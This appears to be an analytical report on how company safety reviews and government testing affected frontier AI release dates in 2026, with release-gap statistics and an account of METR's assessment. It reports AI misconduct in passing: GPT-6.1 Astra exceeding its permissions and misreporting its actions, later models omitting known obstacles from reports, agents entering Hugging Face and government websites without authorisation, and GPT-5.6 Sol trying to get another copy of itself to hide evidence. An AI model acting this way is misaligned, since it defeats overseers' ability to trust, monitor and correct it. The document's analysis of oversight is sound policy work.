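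Both cases also came when the June order was only days or weeks old and officials had not finished the tests it called for. A settled process with published criteria could be faster. But the companies had the attention of cabinet members and strong commercial reasons to agree to whatever would restore access. A compulsory system that covered more developers would have to work without cabinet-level attention to each one.

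The cases are better evidence of how a delay arises. In both, the time went to improving safeguards, checking the improvements and reaching agreement with officials, rather than to completing a fixed testing period on a finished model. A rule that set only a minimum number of testing days would not limit how long those steps took, so a company whose model raised concerns could wait well beyond the minimum.

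## Companies' own safety reviews and the releases they held back

Three times in 2026, an AI company kept a frontier model from the general public without a known government order or request. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic disclosed in November that it had paused general releases of new frontier models. The public got a comparable model 63 days after the first decision and 50 days after the second. Both waits were much longer than the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its public launch.

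### How a safety case review works

Suppose a company wants to release a model to the public. Staff write down a safety claim, for instance that public access will not noticeably help anyone build a biological weapon. They gather relevant test results and explain why they support the claim. Other staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, look for weak points in the argument, and senior managers decide whether it is good enough. If it isn't, the company can strengthen the safeguards, retrain the model, restrict who may use it or drop the release. A repaired model needs new evidence, so at least part of the review starts again.

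*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of argument that safety cases for frontier models usually rely on. In an inability argument, the company shows that the model lacks the dangerous skill. In a control argument, the company accepts that the model may have the skill and shows that safeguards would prevent harm. In an alignment argument, the company shows that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

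The type of safety argument a company makes affects its release schedule. A company can often make an inability argument from tests on an early checkpoint, with a margin for later improvement, but a control argument has to wait for finished safeguards. Inability arguments become harder to make as models become more capable. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous in that field, and more of its review has to happen shortly before launch.

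Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies set paired thresholds in advance. If a model reaches a certain level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company pauses development or deployment. As a hypothetical example, a company might decide that a model able to complete half of a set of hacking tasks needs safeguards that stop 99% of attempts to use it for those tasks.

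Most companies' policies were much vaguer than this in 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse. But outsiders can't use such documents to predict how long a failed review would delay a release.

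### Which reviews cover internal use

The three largest developers differ in who reviews a model and at what point.

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, it also publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, which covers internal use. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a release. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies to describe such a risk officer in detail.

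Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before public release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

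The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a "safety case" review before an external launch once a model reaches a "critical capability level". The company extended the review to large-scale internal deployment for models with advanced AI research abilities.

| Company | Main documents | Who decides | Review before public release | Review before internal use |
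|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card and periodic risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Yes | For some models |
| OpenAI | Capabilities report and safeguards report | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Yes, at "High" or above | Yes, at "Critical"; alignment tests since Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case | A corporate governance body | Yes, at a critical capability level | For large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |

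Companies change these policies often. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. More recently, however, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

None of the three companies has published how long it takes to write or review a safety case. The closest figure is in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes a 24-hour alignment review before the company opened an early version to widespread internal use. A full safety case for public release has to cover much more, but staff can write most of it while tests are still running, so it may delay the release by only the few days between the last results and the decision.

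### Mythos Preview: limited to selected organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

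Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold the model back, so outsiders might not have been able to predict the public release date even from a precise written policy.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5, the first publicly available model of the same class, came out on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Anthropic had planned to try new cyber safeguards on a less capable Opus model first, and to use what it learned to release Mythos-class models more widely. Some of the 63 days therefore went into building safeguards, but Anthropic was also developing a new version of the model and would have needed some of that time even without the safeguards.

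The company also waited because software maintainers outside it needed time to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Faster safety tests would not have sped up those repairs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: dropped and replaced

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that describes the model as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

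On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permissions and how it reported its own actions.

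The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, while the Journal called it a cancellation. Later events fit a cancellation better, and GPT-6.1 Astra almost certainly never shipped. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) shows that OpenAI also compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, although it compared the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol.

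It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a separately trained model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it only as a new frontier model. The length of the delay therefore depends on when one starts counting.

| Starting point | Days until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's system card, 3 September | 75 |
| Decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | 50 |
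| Earliest planned launch, 1 October | 47 |
| Latest planned launch, 31 October | 17 |

The last two rows come closest to measuring added delay, because they start from the month OpenAI had meant to launch. The public went without a better Astra model for 17 to 47 days. If OpenAI had always meant to release GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the hold removed one release from the sequence without changing the date of the next. The hold did not affect the rest of the GPT-6.1 family, and GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October.

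OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the replacement models on launch day. According to Mowshowitz's summary, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have judged the new fault milder or given more weight to other results. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how far it fell short of OpenAI's release standard or whether that standard changed.

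OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It made this change before launch and did not announce a delay.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell below the standard it thinks more capable models need. The pause had already delayed some launches.

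Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause the same day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but neither report includes its start date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the pause started after that release, it had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei disclosed it.

Amodei's six-week delay applies to the start of training for the next model. The pause on releases has no stated length and will last until the classifiers are good enough. Some coverage confused the two. Johnson presents six weeks as the length of the release delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the decision as a pause in the model's release.

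Repairs on this scale take staff away from building models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves could slow later releases too.

The companies may never release some of the models they have held back. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI and reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some people at the companies have discussed keeping such models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

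### Does repair take longer than review?

The held-back releases suggest that companies spend more time fixing the problems a review finds than doing the review itself. The evidence is mixed, and nobody has published both durations for the same model.

| Case | Finding the problem | From the finding to a public release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 24 hours for one early review; the rest unpublished | 63 days, to Fable 5 |
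| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unpublished | 50 days, to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours for AISI's universal jailbreak | Unpublished |
| GPT-5.6 | More than a month of outside attacks | Repairs made during the same month |
| Fable 5 | Weeks of testing before launch | 19 days, including talks with the government |
| Anthropic's November pause | Unpublished | No end date |

The first two cases fit the hypothesis, though the waits include ordinary development work as well as repairs. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 do not, since Anthropic finished its repair in under three weeks and OpenAI made its repairs during testing.

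Much of the difference probably comes from what needs repair. A classifier is separate from the model, so engineers can replace it without retraining the model. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was in how it behaved during long tasks, and seems to have been closely linked to the persistence that made it more useful. Removing the fault may take more training, followed by tests of whether the model has lost abilities or learned to hide the behaviour. Anthropic's November pause shows that work on classifiers can also be slow if the company decides they need a higher standard throughout.

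The known holds say little about how often a repair is needed, which matters for the average delay:

Average added delay = delay from the review + share of models that fail × repair time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review adds 5 days to every launch and a failed model takes 50 days to repair. If one model in ten fails, repairs add 5 days to the average launch, the same as reviews. If one in five fails, repairs add 10 days. Companies would then save more time by finding faults earlier in training than by reviewing faster, although any single launch might still have almost no delay.

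### What a legal mandate would add

If a law had given the US government 30 days to test GPT-6.1 Astra, starting on 28 September, the period would have ended on 28 October. That was 20 days before the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out, so the law would not have lengthened the public's wait. A law that required 30 days with the final version of GPT-6.2 Astra might have added some delay, depending on how early OpenAI finished that version.

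A mandate therefore looks redundant for companies that already hold back models they consider unsafe, but it would matter more for a company inclined to launch anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he writes that frontier developers in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone can therefore lose much of its lead. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If one company lowers its standard, others can follow without breaking their own policies.

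A law could also change who decides whether to release a model. Employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and under most company policies those executives make the final decision. An outside tester with power to block a release could stop a model that the executives would have approved. Most of the delay from a mandate might then come from a few disputed models.

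Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests of risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. His November essay proposes testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants the authorities to block training or deployment when a model passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a block could delay a model for much longer than a fixed test.

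But the companies may have held back releases partly in response to the law, or to the prospect of it. OpenAI announced its hold on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, and shortly after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed its pause in an essay proposing legislation, 11 days after its shares began trading. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began, and that a coalition had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

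The timing doesn't prove a motive, and Amodei offers a different explanation. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a costly safety practice, gains recruits and customers because of it, and so pushes its rivals to do the same. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement, so caution did not lose it investors' support that day, though they may have been reacting to something else in the news.

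California's SB 53 already gives some voluntary promises legal force, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Internal test results showing a serious fault could also hurt a company in court if it launched the model and someone was harmed.

If companies slowed their releases because they expected a mandate, comparing release dates before and after the mandate would understate the effect of regulation, since part of that effect would appear in the "before" period. Attributing every earlier slowdown to an expected mandate could overstate the effect, because a company that slowed down after an incident might have done so even if it expected no law.

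### Reviewing the whole company on a timetable

Per-release reviews put pressure on both the company and the evaluators, because the evaluators know that a launch may be on hold until they finish. Periodic assessments avoid this because they take place at set times, whether or not the company is about to release a model. METR piloted the approach in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

The exercise behind that report ran from February to March, and METR carried out a second from August to October. The first report came out at least a month after its assessment period ended. No company had to delay a launch to fit this timetable.

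METR recommends that evaluators assess alignment, control and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For alignment, they examine incidents inside the company and ask whether training may have hidden signs of worse behaviour. For control, they ask whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Evaluators can learn little about any of these from a short test of one model before launch, because the answers depend on internal records and on how staff use several models over months.

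The timetable also leaves gaps, and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 all came out between the end of the first exercise and the start of the second. METR has tested individual models alongside its periodic assessments, evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, when the second exercise was under way.

The scope is also narrower than that of a full safety case. METR concentrates on loss of control, whereas officials intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 mainly because of concerns about hacking and safeguards. Someone would still have to check shortly before launch whether the public could bypass a new model's filters.

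Periodic assessments also depend on the companies' cooperation. METR accepts no payment for the work, which protects its independence, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given it the model access it uses. METR cannot block a release if it finds a serious problem.

Evaluators who stay inside a company could close some of the gaps between exercises. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture working with what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". They could examine a model during training and internal use, without requiring a separate testing period before launch. Anthropic would still have to decide how to respond to a warning that arrived in the final week before release.

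## Release dates before and after government testing expanded

After the US government expanded its testing in mid-2026, the median gap between flagship releases rose from 49 days to 75 at OpenAI and fell from 74 days to 39 at Anthropic. Google's rose or fell depending on which of its models count. If testing had suddenly added months to every release, all three companies should have had one unusually long gap soon after the expansion.

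The expansion can be dated from either CAISI's new testing agreements of 5 May 2026 or Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. Of the three companies, only Google was new to CAISI's testing in May. The other two were already part of it, so for them the comparison is between less government testing and more.

### Which releases count

The count below includes each new version number in a company's flagship line. OpenAI's flagships are o3, the main GPT models and later the Astra models. Anthropic's are Opus and Fable, and Google's are the Pro models, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. The count excludes cheaper models such as Sonnet and Flash, updates that keep the same version number, and OpenAI's "Pro" modes, which use more computing power on each answer. It does include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic had no Opus model of that generation.

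Dates up to mid-August 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Later dates come from launch announcements and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notices to developers.

| OpenAI | Gap (days) | Anthropic | Gap (days) | Google | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5*, 27 Feb 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | – | Gemini 2.0 Pro*, 5 Feb 2025 | – |
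| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 | 54 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 232 |
| GPT-5.1*, 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | Gemini 4 Argon, Oct 2026 | 224–249 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov 2026 | 15–40 |
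| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | | |
| GPT-5.6, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Opus 5*, 24 Jul 2026 | 45 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 39 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Opus 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | | |
| | | Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 48 | | |

The date for GPT-6 Astra is when selected organisations got access, a few days before paying subscribers did. The ranges for Google allow for Argon launching on any day from 1 to 26 October.

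A stricter rule counts a release only if the model was stronger than everything the company had already offered to the public, again ignoring OpenAI's Pro modes. This removes the four models with an asterisk. Epoch AI's scores are enough to apply the rule up to mid-August. For later models, the evidence is the companies' own comparisons. Opus 5.5, for example, still counts because it beats Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

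### The gaps before and after

A gap counts as "after" if the later of its two releases came after the date in question. The number of gaps is in brackets.

| Company and dividing date | Median before | Median after | Stricter rule, before | Stricter rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, either date | 49 days (7) | 75 days (3) | 56 days (5) | 75 days (3) |
| Anthropic, 5 May | 75 days (5) | 40.5 days (6) | 75 days (5) | 42 days (5) |
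| Anthropic, 2 June | 74 days (6) | 39 days (5) | 74 days (6) | 34.5 days (4) |
| Google, either date | 93 days (3) | 132 days (2) | 162.5 days (2) | 132 days (2) |

The choice between the two dates hardly matters, since Opus 4.8 was the only flagship released between them.

OpenAI's apparent slowdown is based on only three gaps between releases, all within the range of its earlier gaps, which ran from 28 to 113 days. If three of OpenAI's ten gaps were drawn at random, their median would be 75 days or more a third of the time.

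OpenAI's own decisions also contributed to the gaps. The 77-day gap includes the 13 days when the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But OpenAI then slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "Critical" level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It later dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have split the last gap of 75 days into two shorter ones if it had launched in October as planned.

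Anthropic's speed-up is less likely to be chance. In the same shuffling exercise, with 2 June as the dividing date, the median is 39 days or less only about 6% of the time. But part of the change comes from Anthropic selling two flagship lines instead of one. The Fable models came out 84 and 69 days apart, and the Opus models after 2 June came out 57 and 60 days apart. The earlier median for Opus alone was 73 days, so the gap between Opus releases shrank by about two weeks, compared with about five weeks when both lines are counted together.

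Google's median rises under the main rule but falls under the stricter one because the stricter rule drops Gemini 2.0 Pro, which raises the "before" figure from 93 days to 162.5. Counting Google's cheaper models changes the result even more. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, above every earlier Google model. Google then documented an even stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). If both Flash models count, Google's median gap after the order is about five weeks instead of more than four months.

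Tiny score differences can also determine which models count under the stricter rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06, above GPT-5.5's 158.67 but slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. Including Pro modes in the comparison would therefore remove GPT-5.6 from the list, leave a gap of 133 days, and raise OpenAI's "after" median to 104 days. Epoch AI's 90% range for Sol runs from 158.72 to 164.44, so its ranking relative to GPT-5.5 Pro is very uncertain.

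### Other counts of release speed

Most published analyses find that releases sped up, but none was designed to measure the effect of testing. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap across all seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
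| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | About 8 days |

(The last figure is the number of days in the half-year divided by 23.) The average company on this list went from a release about every 106 days in 2025 to one every 55 days in the half-year. Most of the half-year came before the June order, so the acceleration had already begun, and a simple before-and-after comparison would partly reflect it.

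The acceleration is uneven. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested the academic Ethan Mollick's June 2026 claim that AI was visibly speeding up releases only at Anthropic and OpenAI. It plotted the running total of major releases by five companies since early 2023 and found that two were speeding up and three were not. By September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was saying that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

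These counts depend heavily on how a release is defined. *Plotting AI model release cadence* lists 11 major OpenAI releases up to the second quarter of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, which uses a broader tracker of ten companies, lists 63 OpenAI releases out of 223.

Keenable also measured the average time between changes of benchmark leader, using the last five changes. It fell from 147.2 days at the end of 2024 to 15.8 a year later, then rose to 28.2 by July 2026. Epoch AI's index shows a similar slowdown in 2026. Between the end of March 2025 and 5 May 2026, the median gap between new records was 49 days, based on nine gaps. The next three gaps were 47, 86 and 67 days. The 86-day gap ended with GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had slowed for its own tests, so longer gaps between records are weak evidence about government testing.

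### From training to release

If testing delays every release by the same amount, the gaps between releases don't change, so the lag between the end of training and release would be a more useful measure. Two cases from 2026 put a limit on that lag.

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) was in May. Anthropic therefore finished training, tested and launched the model within 54 to 84 days of the cutoff. Testing can account for only part of that time, since much of it must have been spent on training.

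The Gemini 4 timetable was also short. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported in late July that Google had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for the next generation. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* assumed that the run started on 21 July, allowed for standard evaluation times, and forecast a median launch date of 15 June 2027, with a 10% chance of a launch before 15 March 2027. Google launched Argon in October, at most 97 days after the assumed start.

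If the start date is right, all the remaining training and testing fitted into about 14 weeks. FutureSearch's forecasting error shows how hard it is to estimate when a company would have released a model without testing. An analyst who used that forecast as the baseline would have concluded that government testing made Gemini 4's release eight months earlier.

### What a delay costs in capability

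The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. If every company's releases were delayed by the same number of days, the best public model would score lower, on average, by that rate multiplied by the length of the delay.

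| Delay | Example | Index points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | GPT-5.6's limited preview | 0.5 |
| 30 days | The longest government access under the June order | 1.2 |
| 50 days | From the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra to its replacement | 1.9 |
| 90 days | The review in the rejected draft of the order | 3.5 |
| 180 days | OpenAI's preparation of GPT-4 for release | 6.9 |

Epoch AI describes a gap of 8 points as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A 30-day delay is equivalent to about a seventh of that gap.

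The 1.2-point loss from a 30-day delay is also small compared with the differences between leading models. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 130 days. The two models launched only 67 days apart, a pace of about 27 points a year. If that pace lasted, a 30-day delay would lose 2.2 points instead of 1.2, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

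The best score among publicly available models rises in jumps, so the effect of a particular delay can be far from the average. Holding back Fable 5.2 for 30 days would have left that score five points lower until another company released something as good. Holding back GPT-5.6 Sol probably didn't lower the score, because during its limited preview the public could already use GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores slightly higher, and Fable 5 was back on sale from 1 July. People still went without a newer model that might have suited their work better, which a single best score doesn't capture.

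Fable 5's withdrawal lowered the best public score for 19 days, from 162.48 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71.

Scores were somewhat below trend during the summer. On 13 August, Fable 5 still held the record, two points, or about 52 days of progress, below Epoch AI's trend line. GPT-6 Astra later scored nearly four points above the line, and Fable 5.2 about six points above it, at the upper edge of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. (Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results arrive, so figures from September and November are only roughly comparable.) The scores of publicly available models have therefore not stayed below the earlier trend since the June order, though the recent scores might have come sooner without testing.

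A month may matter more commercially than one would expect from 1.2 points. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the average frontier model stays on top for 41 days. A company that waited 30 days while its rivals did not could lose most of its time in the lead. If every company waited equally long, their times in the lead would not change.

### Why release dates cannot isolate the effect of testing

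Too much else changed in 2026 to isolate the effect of testing. AI was speeding up the companies' research, which shortens the gaps between releases, while security incidents and the companies' own caution lengthened them. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would reassess how it develops frontier models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Anthropic called for slower frontier development. Its first release after that call, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), was Opus 5.5, which came only 21 days after Fable 5.1.

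Companies also choose what to call a new version. OpenAI marketed GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. Sol does not count here because it is a cheaper model, but it might well have counted if OpenAI had called it "GPT-6.1 Astra Lite".

Companies in other countries would be a natural comparison group because US officials do not review their models before launch. But a difference in release pace between American and Chinese companies would be hard to attribute to American testing, because Chinese companies have their own compulsory filing and different limits on computing power.

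The dates are evidence against a large, sudden delay at Anthropic. It released Fable 5 on 9 June and four more flagships by 9 November, 153 days later. If the wait before release had grown by 90 days in that time, Anthropic would have had to finish those four models within 63 days, or about one every 16 days, which is more than four times its earlier pace.

The evidence against a large delay is weaker for OpenAI. Its shortest earlier gap between releases was 28 days. Even if it finished GPT-5.6 that quickly after GPT-5.5, the wait before release could have grown by at most 49 days for that model. A delay that built up over several releases could be longer. An extra 30 days would be well within the normal variation at either company.

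Several other results are weak evidence either way. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, but only a week after the June order. Steady gaps between releases could also occur if testing delayed every release by the same amount. Google's long wait before Argon is ambiguous. Google missed a June launch for Gemini 3.5 Pro during that time, and 9to5Google reported in July that Google was testing the model with partners and would launch it "as soon as it's ready". That could mean Google was doing safety work or that the model was not good enough yet.

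A better test would compare models that the government reviews with models that it doesn't. If reviews cause long delays, releases of flagships above the classified cyber threshold should slow down while the same company's weaker models keep their pace. Google's releases in the summer of 2026 fit that pattern, with three Flash models between 21 July and 2 September and no new Pro, but trouble training Gemini 3.5 Pro would explain them equally well. The government has not disclosed which models exceeded the threshold, so outsiders can't yet make the comparison.

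## What happens inside the company while the public waits

A company's staff can usually keep using a model, training it further and building on it while outsiders test it before its public release. Measurements from 2026 show no slowdown in internal progress as government testing expanded, and a marked speed-up at Anthropic and OpenAI. The clearest slowdowns in internal work came when companies themselves paused training or limited what their staff could do with a model.

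A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, and an evaluator needs access to only a few of them. During the evaluation, employees can use the other copies to write code, design experiments or generate training data. Engineers can also keep training from the checkpoint being tested, so the company may have a better model before the test is over.

### Unreleased models at work

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem that many computer scientists had assumed would always need exponential time. Anthropic reported the result that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said the model had found the core without human input. Anthropic's next public flagship, Fable 5.2, came out 24 days after the discovery. If the internal model was an early version of Fable 5.2, Anthropic had that ability at least 24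 days before the public did. If it was a separate model, it may still be unreleased.

OpenAI evidently began work on its next model before it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Five days later, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing how well the company's models predict text. The chart includes an unreleased model, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this model is a clear step beyond GPT-6.2. The measure covers pretraining, so the newer model may not yet have been a usable assistant.

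METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains that thieves could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could act against the company's wishes. Longer testing before release leaves these risks in place, and it may extend the time in which hardly anyone outside the company knows what the model can do.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared reports of incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI was monitoring internal use closely enough to find relevant incidents.

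### Anthropic: about twice the earlier pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed look inside a company during the months of heavier testing. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

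The main yardstick was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress was "around twice" as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result also depends heavily on whether the unreleased models count. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform*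 and still prefers a mixture, with a large jump at Mythos followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

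The finding only loosely limits how much testing could have slowed Anthropic's internal progress. Even at the low end of METR's range, that progress did not fall below its old pace while CAISI was expanding its work. But the period METR measured began in October 2025, about seven months before the new testing agreements, and CAISI had been testing Anthropic's models before that. Testing may have slowed the company somewhat while AI assistance more than made up for it, and METR's data can't separate the two effects.

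The evidence that might help answer this question is not public. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists details of bottlenecks among the redactions, and one would look there for time lost to outside tests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

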